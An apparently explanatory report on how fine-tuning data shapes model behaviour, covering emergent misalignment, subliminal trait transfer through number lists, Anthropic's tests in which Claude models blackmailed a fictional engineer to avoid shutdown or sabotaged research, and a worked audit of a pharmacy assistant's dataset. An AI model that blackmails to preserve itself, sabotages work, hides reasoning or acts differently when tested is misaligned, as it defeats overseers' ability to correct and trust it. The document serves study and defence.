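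Studies of large models find the effect more often. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the same kind of secure-code control on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. Alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code. The test was small, with eight questions and 30 answers to each.

Model size only partly explains how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. The benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) tested eight open-weight models for several kinds of misbehaviour after fine-tuning on various datasets. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all. All eight models also became less coherent, so some of what looks like bad character may instead reflect lost ability.

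Surface differences between datasets can also mislead researchers. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to confirm that a few good examples reverse misalignment almost at once. After the researchers evened out one such difference while keeping the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied, and that some of it may come from features such as answer length. Wang and colleagues' quick repair of GPT-4o needs to be checked for the same problem.

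In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on particular questions from the internal activity those questions produced before fine-tuning. They also tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a model that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, although the argument from ties implies that such models exist if the network can represent them.

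Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, and also found that fine-tuning reuses functions a model learned in pretraining. Even so, better pretraining data may not protect a model from becoming misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Tice and colleagues in which models pretrained on four different selections of data all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that was least misaligned beforehand.

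### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A careful reader could have caught the insecure code. *Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is harder to catch because the examples look harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design. The labeller is a model instructed to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats. It continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982", and the resulting dataset never mentions the trait. A second model, fine-tuned only on these numbers, sometimes acquires the trait. One replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when a user asked for its favourite animal.

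A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the labeller and the new model started from the same parameters, θ₀, and a small change Δ gave the labeller its trait. On number prompts, the labeller's outputs then differ from the new model's by about JΔ, where J measures how the outputs respond to each parameter. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the new model's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and the labeller's own change is

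$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the new model away from the labeller along Δ, whatever the prompts are about. The step may not transfer the trait, because it also changes the parameters in other ways. If an instruction gave the labeller its trait, as in the cat example, the calculation applies only to the extent that the instruction acts like a small change in the parameters. The calculation doesn't apply at all when the two models started from different parameters, so a developer worried about hidden traits has some reason to use a labeller from another model family.

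Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Researchers have found subliminal learning in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA explains the results in OpenAI's models.

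A curator could read every line of such a dataset and approve it. The numbers are acceptable answers to the prompts, and a model could give the same numbers as the labeller whatever its favourite animal. Someone has to examine the labeller or the trained model to find the trait. Shone and Dunlap report that comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including in models that had acquired traits this way.

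### Learning the rule, or learning to follow rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler failure. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The training prompts included the rule that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test prompts, the rule was that they count as 11, 12 and 13. "Follow the stated rule" and "count every face card as 10" fit the training examples equally well, so the examples don't determine which one the model learns.

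In a second task, the model had to find its way through city streets. It learned to give compass directions, such as "northeast", and was then tested on relative directions, such as "slightly left". Other tests changed only what the model saw. For each test, the researchers started from one fine-tuned checkpoint and continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

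| What changed after training | Starting checkpoint | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Kind of directions, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Kind of directions, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Black cards to red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
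| New York to other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card rows give the share of games solved, the two rows on directions give the share of correct steps, and the last row gives the score on a navigation benchmark. More fine-tuning made the model worse in every row. A score of 1.3% suggests that the model mostly kept giving compass directions after the prompt ruled them out.

Reinforcement learning also used only the training rule, so its reward couldn't settle the question either. Some of its advantage came from practice with feedback from a program that checked each attempt. In the text version of the card game, the score under the new rule rose by 5.99 points with ten checks per game, but by only 0.48 with one. Reinforcement learning also depended on the earlier fine-tuning. When the researchers skipped that stage, the model produced rambling answers and learned nothing. When they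 fine-tuned too much, the model kept following the training rule even after reinforcement learning.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the failure to the prompts in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. In the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, models fine-tuned with one fixed set of instructions kept following it even when given different instructions. Varying the instructions during training produced strong results on unseen variants. Adding written reasoning to the varied instructions extended these results to harder problems, and fine-tuning then matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines. The argument from ties would suggest this result, because once the training prompts contain different rules that require different answers, a model that ignores the rule no longer has the lowest loss.

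In robot control, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning handled new meanings and new conditions for carrying out a movement better than fine-tuning did, but handled visual changes no better. All its demonstrations came from a motion-planning program and may have been less varied than human ones. In all three studies, it is useful for someone judging the dataset to ask which features of the prompt never varied, because a model may learn to ignore them.

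### Teaching an assistant not to blackmail

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to what the training data covered. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude harmless was ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted alone with tools. The researchers suspect that the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

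They first tried the obvious remedy of training on cases like the test. They generated scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to do so. Then they had the labeller write new answers with extra instructions about ethics, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets, but the second set contained more reasoning about why.

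In another dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. The user asks for advice about a situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. None of the chats involve an AI using tools or facing shutdown.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misaligned behaviour in three tests |
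|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The three tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The 15% in the second row is striking because every training example was an acceptable answer to a prompt much like the test. Training on the advice dataset matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data, and it also led to better scores on a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the tests had not improved scores on such audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in situations far from its training data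 much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also placed an instruction to be ruthless in front of well-behaved answers during training, which reduced misalignment more than training on the same answers without it. As in the teaching control, changing the prompts changed what the model learned from the same answers. In the earlier experiment on special-cased code, changing the prompts did harm instead.

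Researchers also trained models on text that contained no example answers to users, including documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on the stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Few if any of the stories were about blackmail, and many showed only an AI coping with an awkward conversation. The researchers don't know whether the emotional maturity in these stories matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

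Models learned the constitution's content less well from documents converted into questions and answers than from the original documents. The improvement from training on documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, at least in the smaller Haiku-class models.

### Would an explanation rule out the wrong models?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. Their results fit that conclusion but don't rule out other explanations. The most important step in building the advice dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer to agree better with the constitution. Without this step, misalignment was 19% instead of 1%. But rewriting can improve the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. The ethical instructions for the test-like cases could also have changed the tone and thoroughness of the answers.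 They repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set, which controls for the number of examples but not for differences in the quality of the advice, tone or thoroughness.

A cleaner experiment would keep the prompts and recommended actions the same, and compare good reasons with irrelevant text of the same length. A stronger one would compare two different reasons for the same actions. Suppose every example shows an assistant declining to open a network port. In one dataset it explains that nobody has approved the change, and in the other that open ports are always too dangerous. The trained models then receive an approved request to open a port. If models trained on the first dataset open it and models trained on the second decline, the reasons have affected behaviour that the recorded actions didn't determine.

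*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents discussing a *model spec*, a description of how a model should behave. Two models with different specs could then adopt different values from identical fine-tuning data. This is good evidence that explanations can influence which model training finds among those that fit the data equally well. A mistaken explanation could therefore push a model toward the wrong values even if every answer in the dataset were correct.

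Training data can shift a model's average behavior without making the results more consistent from run to run. Suppose nine of ten training runs on plain answers produce a model that never misbehaves and the tenth produces one that misbehaves 30% of the time, while ten runs on explained answers each produce a model that misbehaves 3% of the time. The averages are equal, but a developer can predict the next run only in the second case. Measuring this variation takes many runs on the same data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used two seeds per model, and Wang and colleagues used three per dataset, which is enough to reveal instability but not to estimate how often it occurs.

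A model may also learn to write good explanations without using them to decide what to do, because explanations in the training data are also text to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this and found that, across their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also answered open questions about values better and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but the models differed in how much training they had, which could have improved all three. The models also described "Claude's" beliefs differently from the beliefs they called their own, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

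### Situations the tests haven't reached

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues' first remedy also generalised poorly, and they found better ones by trying many versions of their datasets. But that search weakens their evidence somewhat. Although the blackmail tests were unlike the advice data, researchers who keep the datasets that do best on a test are partly fitting to it. The broader audit is therefore a useful second check.

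Both sets of tests cover a limited list of failures. Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out harmful autonomous actions that their tests don't detect, and they have no systematic evidence about how their methods work as models become more capable. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's mid-sized and smaller models, and other developers may get different results.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this risk by using models whose pretraining predated the publication of the blackmail scenario. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reported that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests helped rank models even though the rates they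 measured differed from those in real use.

A model's written reasons are also becoming weaker evidence of why it acted. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such a model gives an admirable explanation for leaving a port closed, an examiner can't assume that the explanation produced the decision. The approved-request test avoids this problem because it relies on what the model does when two reasons call for different actions.

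## Checking a dataset: a worked example

Someone who has to approve a dataset can check much of this with a few reviewers and some arithmetic. In this example, the company and its numbers are invented, but the results credited to named studies are real. A pharmacy chain wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. It has 12,000 questions, and 24 pharmacists have each answered 500 of them.

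### Writing down the claim

The company first chooses the reading of "outer aligned" that covers only the training distribution. It claims that, on this distribution, a model matching the labellers would give an unsafe answer to at most 1 in 1,000 questions. It also claims that the questions in the dataset resemble those that customers ask.

An answer is unsafe if a customer who followed it could end up needing medical care. At 2,000 questions a day, the limit allows two such answers daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by the number of queries, for existing models, and warns that the total depends on what counts as a failure. In one setting, 6.1% of GPT-OSS's outputs were gibberish and almost none of Gemma's were, so counting gibberish as failure raises GPT-OSS's total but barely changes Gemma's.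 The pharmacy counts needless referrals to a doctor separately, because otherwise an assistant that referred every customer would pass.

### Answering 500 questions twice

For 500 randomly chosen questions, a second pharmacist writes an answer without seeing the first pharmacist's. Two people rarely write the same text, so a third pharmacist sorts each answer by its advice to the customer: take the medicine, avoid it, or speak to someone first. The advice matches in 430 pairs, or 86%. In a similar check described in *MedPRMBench* (2026), physicians marked errors in medical reasoning a second time for 1,000 items and agreed on 84.7% of the steps.

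The reasons for the 70 mismatches matter more than the percentage. In 45, the question left out a detail, such as the customer's age, and the two pharmacists made different assumptions about it. In 15, one pharmacist was more cautious than the other, and both answers were defensible. In the remaining 10, one answer was wrong.

The company has labellers rewrite the 45 so that the answer asks for the missing fact. It also looks for similar questions in the rest of the dataset. Its head pharmacist sets a policy for the 15, and labellers correct the remaining ten. Discarding all 70 would be quicker, but the model would have fewer examples of what to do when a question is incomplete.

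Some evidence supports putting missing information first. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied physicians who graded chatbots' medical answers and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so clearer questions won't remove most disagreement.

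### Unsafe answers, labeller by labeller

Two reviewers separately read 100 answers from each labeller, 2,400 in all. Each flags 36 as unsafe, and 24 answers are flagged by both. A third pharmacist confirms all 48 flagged answers, so at least 2% of the sample is unsafe. That is 20 times the limit, but not a surprising rate for experts. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a reviewer judged 19 of 150 answers written by radiation oncology experts potentially harmful, and 8 of 50 answers written by a model.

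The reviewers agree on 99% of the answers, mainly because nearly all of them are safe. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}=\frac{0.9900-0.9705}{1-0.9705}\approx 0.66$$

Kappa can look poor when one label is rare. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters gave identical clinical-risk scores 98.2% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.49. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) prefers a measure called Gwet's AC1 for such data, which gives 0.99 for these scores. Neither number measures how many unsafe answers a reviewer misses, which is what the company needs to know.

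Each reviewer caught 24 of the 36 unsafe answers the other found, or two thirds. If their misses are independent, the sample contains about 36 × 36/24 = 54 unsafe answers, including six that both reviewers missed. Those 54 are 2.25% of the sample, which implies about 270 unsafe answers in the whole dataset.

One labeller wrote 14 of the 48 answers confirmed to be wrong, many of them telling people on blood thinners that ibuprofen is fine. The other 23 labellers wrote between zero and four each, about what chance would produce if they all had the same 1.5% error rate, so ranking them would be pointless. Discarding the outlier's work would lose more than 400 good answers and lower the confirmed error rate only from 2.0% to 1.5%. Borgohain and Mariathas found even less benefit in their data, where dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.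 The company reads everything this labeller wrote, which it can do only because it recorded who wrote each answer. It then corrects the errors and searches the other labellers' answers for the same mistake.

The remaining errors are scattered, so a spot check won't remove them. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), clinical experts reviewed a 10% sample after each round of generation and used their comments to improve the next round. In the final audit, 94.8% of the reviewed items passed, and the researchers revised or removed those that failed. If the sample was representative, about one in twenty of the unread items had similar faults. *ListQA* (2026) describes a stricter process for factual questions. A second person checked every item, and the team discarded 10% and corrected others where needed. The team then audited 481 questions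 to measure the remaining errors.

If each full reading catches two thirds of the remaining unsafe answers, the pharmacy's rate falls from 2.25% to 0.75%, then 0.25%, then 0.08%. Errors that no reviewer recognises will remain after all three readings. At two minutes an answer, the three readings take 1,200 hours. *CQA-Eval* (2025) reports that experts who rated only a few sentences of a clinical answer gave ratings comparable to those who rated every sentence. Rating fewer sentences saves money when the aim is an average score, but here a single dangerous sentence makes an answer unsafe, so the company pays for full readings.

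### What the filter keeps

The company had planned to have another model score the answers for helpfulness and keep the best. In a trial, this filter accepted 96% of answers about storage but only 60% of those about interactions between medicines. The target depends on which answers to the same questions the filter keeps.

Half of the labellers' answers about interactions tell the customer to speak to a pharmacist first. The filter accepts 45% of these and 75% of the more direct answers, so the share of cautious answers falls from 50% to 37.5%. Some of the rejected answers may have been needlessly cautious, but the scoring model rated helpfulness and was not instructed to check whether the caution was needed. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a model's ratings of medical answers agreed only weakly with physicians' ratings.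 The pharmacy decides to use the filter only for formatting faults and to leave medical judgements to its reviewers.

A filter of this sort has already led a released model to comply with some harmful requests. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, examined OLMo 2, an open model whose developers followed fine-tuning with training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. GPT-4o's scores determined which answer was preferred, and in some pairs the preferred answer complied with a harmful request. The trained model complied about 7% of the time when a harmful request ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit, while the checkpoint from before this stage almost never did. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious of 378,341 pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. Although training on pairs is not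 imitation, a filter that favours the wrong answer can also corrupt a dataset used for imitation.

### What the base model already knows

Next, the company takes 1,000 claims from the recorded answers, turns them into questions and asks the base model each question 20 times. This resembles the test that Gekhman and colleagues devised, which Kaplan and colleagues call SLiCK. The pharmacy's model is always right about 620 claims, sometimes right about 230 and never right about 150. Of those 150, 90 concern interactions.

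Training on the unknown claims as they stand would encourage the model to bluff. The company considers four alternatives:

- It could discard those answers, but customers would still ask the questions.
- It could teach the model the facts first. According to Becker and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this by continuing pretraining on relevant facts before fine-tuning.
- It could replace the answers with "I don't know, please ask the pharmacist". *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a recipe that samples the model's own answer to each question and substitutes a refusal if the answer is wrong. With one sample per question, a fact that the model gets right 60% of the time would have a 40% chance of becoming a refusal, so it is better to take several.
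- It could put the medicine's official leaflet in the prompt, both in training and in use.

The company chooses leaflets for claims about interactions, because a needless refusal could leave a customer to guess. It chooses refusals for the other unknown claims. Labellers check that each answer about an interaction follows from its leaflet. Somebody also has to keep the leaflets current, since the rheumatology chatbots mentioned above sometimes repeated outdated information from the guidelines researchers had given them.

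### Comparing the questions with real ones

The company then sorts 2,000 recent messages from its website's contact form by type. It starts from the ten topics in *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems*, which include dosage, storage, interactions and use by special groups of patients. Customers also ask fairly often for help identifying a loose pill, which the list doesn't include.

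| Type of question | Share of dataset | Share of customers' messages | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 14% | 3% | Keep as it is |
| Adult doses | 24% | 20% | Keep as it is |
| Interactions | 9% | 17% | Add 1,000 answers |
| Children and pregnancy | 2% | 12% | Add 1,200 answers |
| Identifying a loose pill | 0% | 4% | Exclude, and refer to a pharmacist |
| Everything else | 51% | 44% | Keep as it is |

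Excluding questions about loose pills takes less work than covering them and is probably safer, since a description such as "small, white and round" fits many medicines. But the assistant must still recognise these questions to refer them, so the dataset needs examples of it doing so. All the new answers go through the earlier checks.

A company without records of its own could use public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), using WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often recent OpenAI models misbehave in use. A related OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports that such predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. Sheahan and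 Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for failures linked to tools and long tasks than for other failures. A general collection would also contain few questions about medicines, so the pharmacy is better off using its contact form.

### After training: the rule of three

The company fine-tunes the model and gives it 3,000 new messages from the contact form. Pharmacists who wrote none of the training answers judge the replies, because the original labellers might overlook their own mistakes. Two pharmacists read each reply.

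The test should use the same instructions, leaflets and decoding settings as the live service. Williams and colleagues had an unreleased model respond to real conversations recorded with an earlier model, and used the results to predict the unreleased model's failure rates. They underestimated the rate of one failure by a factor of 21, apparently because their test environment differed from the live one.

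Suppose first that the reviewers find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. Finding no failures in 3,000 messages gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, while finding none in 300 gives a weaker bound of 1%. Sheahan and Carroll's tests used about 100,000 conversations per model, enough for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.003% of them.

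The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection was before relying on a count of zero. If each of the pharmacy's reviewers independently catches two thirds of unsafe replies, two together catch eight ninths, and the bound rises to about 0.11%. To bring it below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,400 clean replies.

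The reviewers find nine unsafe replies. The observed rate is 0.3%, and the corresponding upper bound is about 0.52%, so the model fails.

### Finding the cause

The remedy depends on the cause, and each of the four causes below has a test that helps distinguish it from the others.

| Cause | Test | Repair | Failures (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers do it too | Put the same question to many labellers. They give the unsafe answer about as often as the model does. | Correct the recorded answers and the labellers' instructions | 2 |
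| Curation favoured it | Compare all the collected answers with those kept. The unsafe answer is more common among those kept. | Change the filter and restore good answers that it rejected | 1 |
| The model could not match the labeller | Try similar questions from the training set whose recorded answers are safe. The model fails on these too, or succeeds only when the prompt supplies the missing fact. | Supply the fact, teach the model to admit ignorance, or use a more capable model | 3 |
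| No example covered it | Search for similar questions and find none. Labellers answer well when asked, and adding their answers to the training set removes the failure. | Add such answers, or exclude the type of question | 3 |

The repair in the last row resembles DAgger, because the labellers answer questions on which this model failed.

No single test is conclusive. If 5% of labellers would give a particular unsafe answer, there is a 29% chance that none of the 24 asked will give it. An answer can also be missing from the training set because a filter deleted every question of its type, and then the second and fourth causes are both present.

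One of the nine failures is a wrong dose of paracetamol for a toddler. The dataset has only four questions about toddlers' doses, one of them with a wrong answer, and the base model hasn't learned the dose limit. The company tries each repair separately and then both together, sampling 100 replies to the question each time. Without repairs, 40 replies are unsafe. Adding the leaflet to the prompt reduces this to 15, correcting and adding examples reduces it to 25, and doing both reduces it to 1. Asking which was the real cause would not help, and Shah had similar doubts about sorting failures into outer and inner. The failure goes in the table's third row because adding the leaflet made the larger difference, but the company makes both repairs.

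Software that traces a failure to particular training examples can narrow the search. But *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that nobody knows which examples in a real dataset caused a failure, so researchers test these tools by planting bad examples. Xiao and Aranguri's method of changing the suspected examples and retraining provides more direct evidence, though it requires a training run for every suspicion.

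### Testing again without fooling oneself

After the repairs, the company tests the model on 3,400 new messages. It can't reuse the old ones, because it has just fixed the failures they revealed. This time the reviewers flag nothing, and the bound is just under 0.1% after allowing for failures the reviewers miss.

That result would be weaker evidence if the company had kept repairing and retesting until it passed. A model whose true failure rate is at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test. Over ten tests, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once, even if the repairs achieve nothing.

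*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound stays valid however often a developer checks it. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that this chance is still at least u. Each output without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1 + u, and each new kind multiplies it by u. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so a developer who sees that happen can reject the claim. For u = 0.1%, this takes about 3,000 outputs with nothing new, the same number as the rule of three. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, which needs some extra tests but works better when new failures appear during testing.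 The paper also extends the method to test questions drawn from a different mix than deployment, and to automatic judges backed by some human checks.

### Failures that a clean test can miss

The pharmacy's 0.1% bound applies to messages like those sent through the contact form that autumn. In a bad flu season, or after the chain starts serving a cancer clinic, the questions will change and the bound will no longer apply. It also covers only ordinary customers, not people who deliberately attack the system. Utah is running a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded that, after about three months, there were no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities by deliberately attacking the system.

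Some failures depend on chance as well as on the question. If a question draws an unsafe reply once in 200 attempts, asking it once will nearly always miss the problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, then used the ten riskiest to predict the worst case among many more questions. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. This works only if the larger set comes from the same source as the smaller one. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a test of a million.

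The way reviewers work can also hide errors. In Utah, physicians initially check every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months they agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. A renewal that the first physician wrongly approved would not have received a second review. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by having outside pharmacists re-read a random sample of the replies that passed, but not if those pharmacists believe the same outdated advice as its own reviewers.
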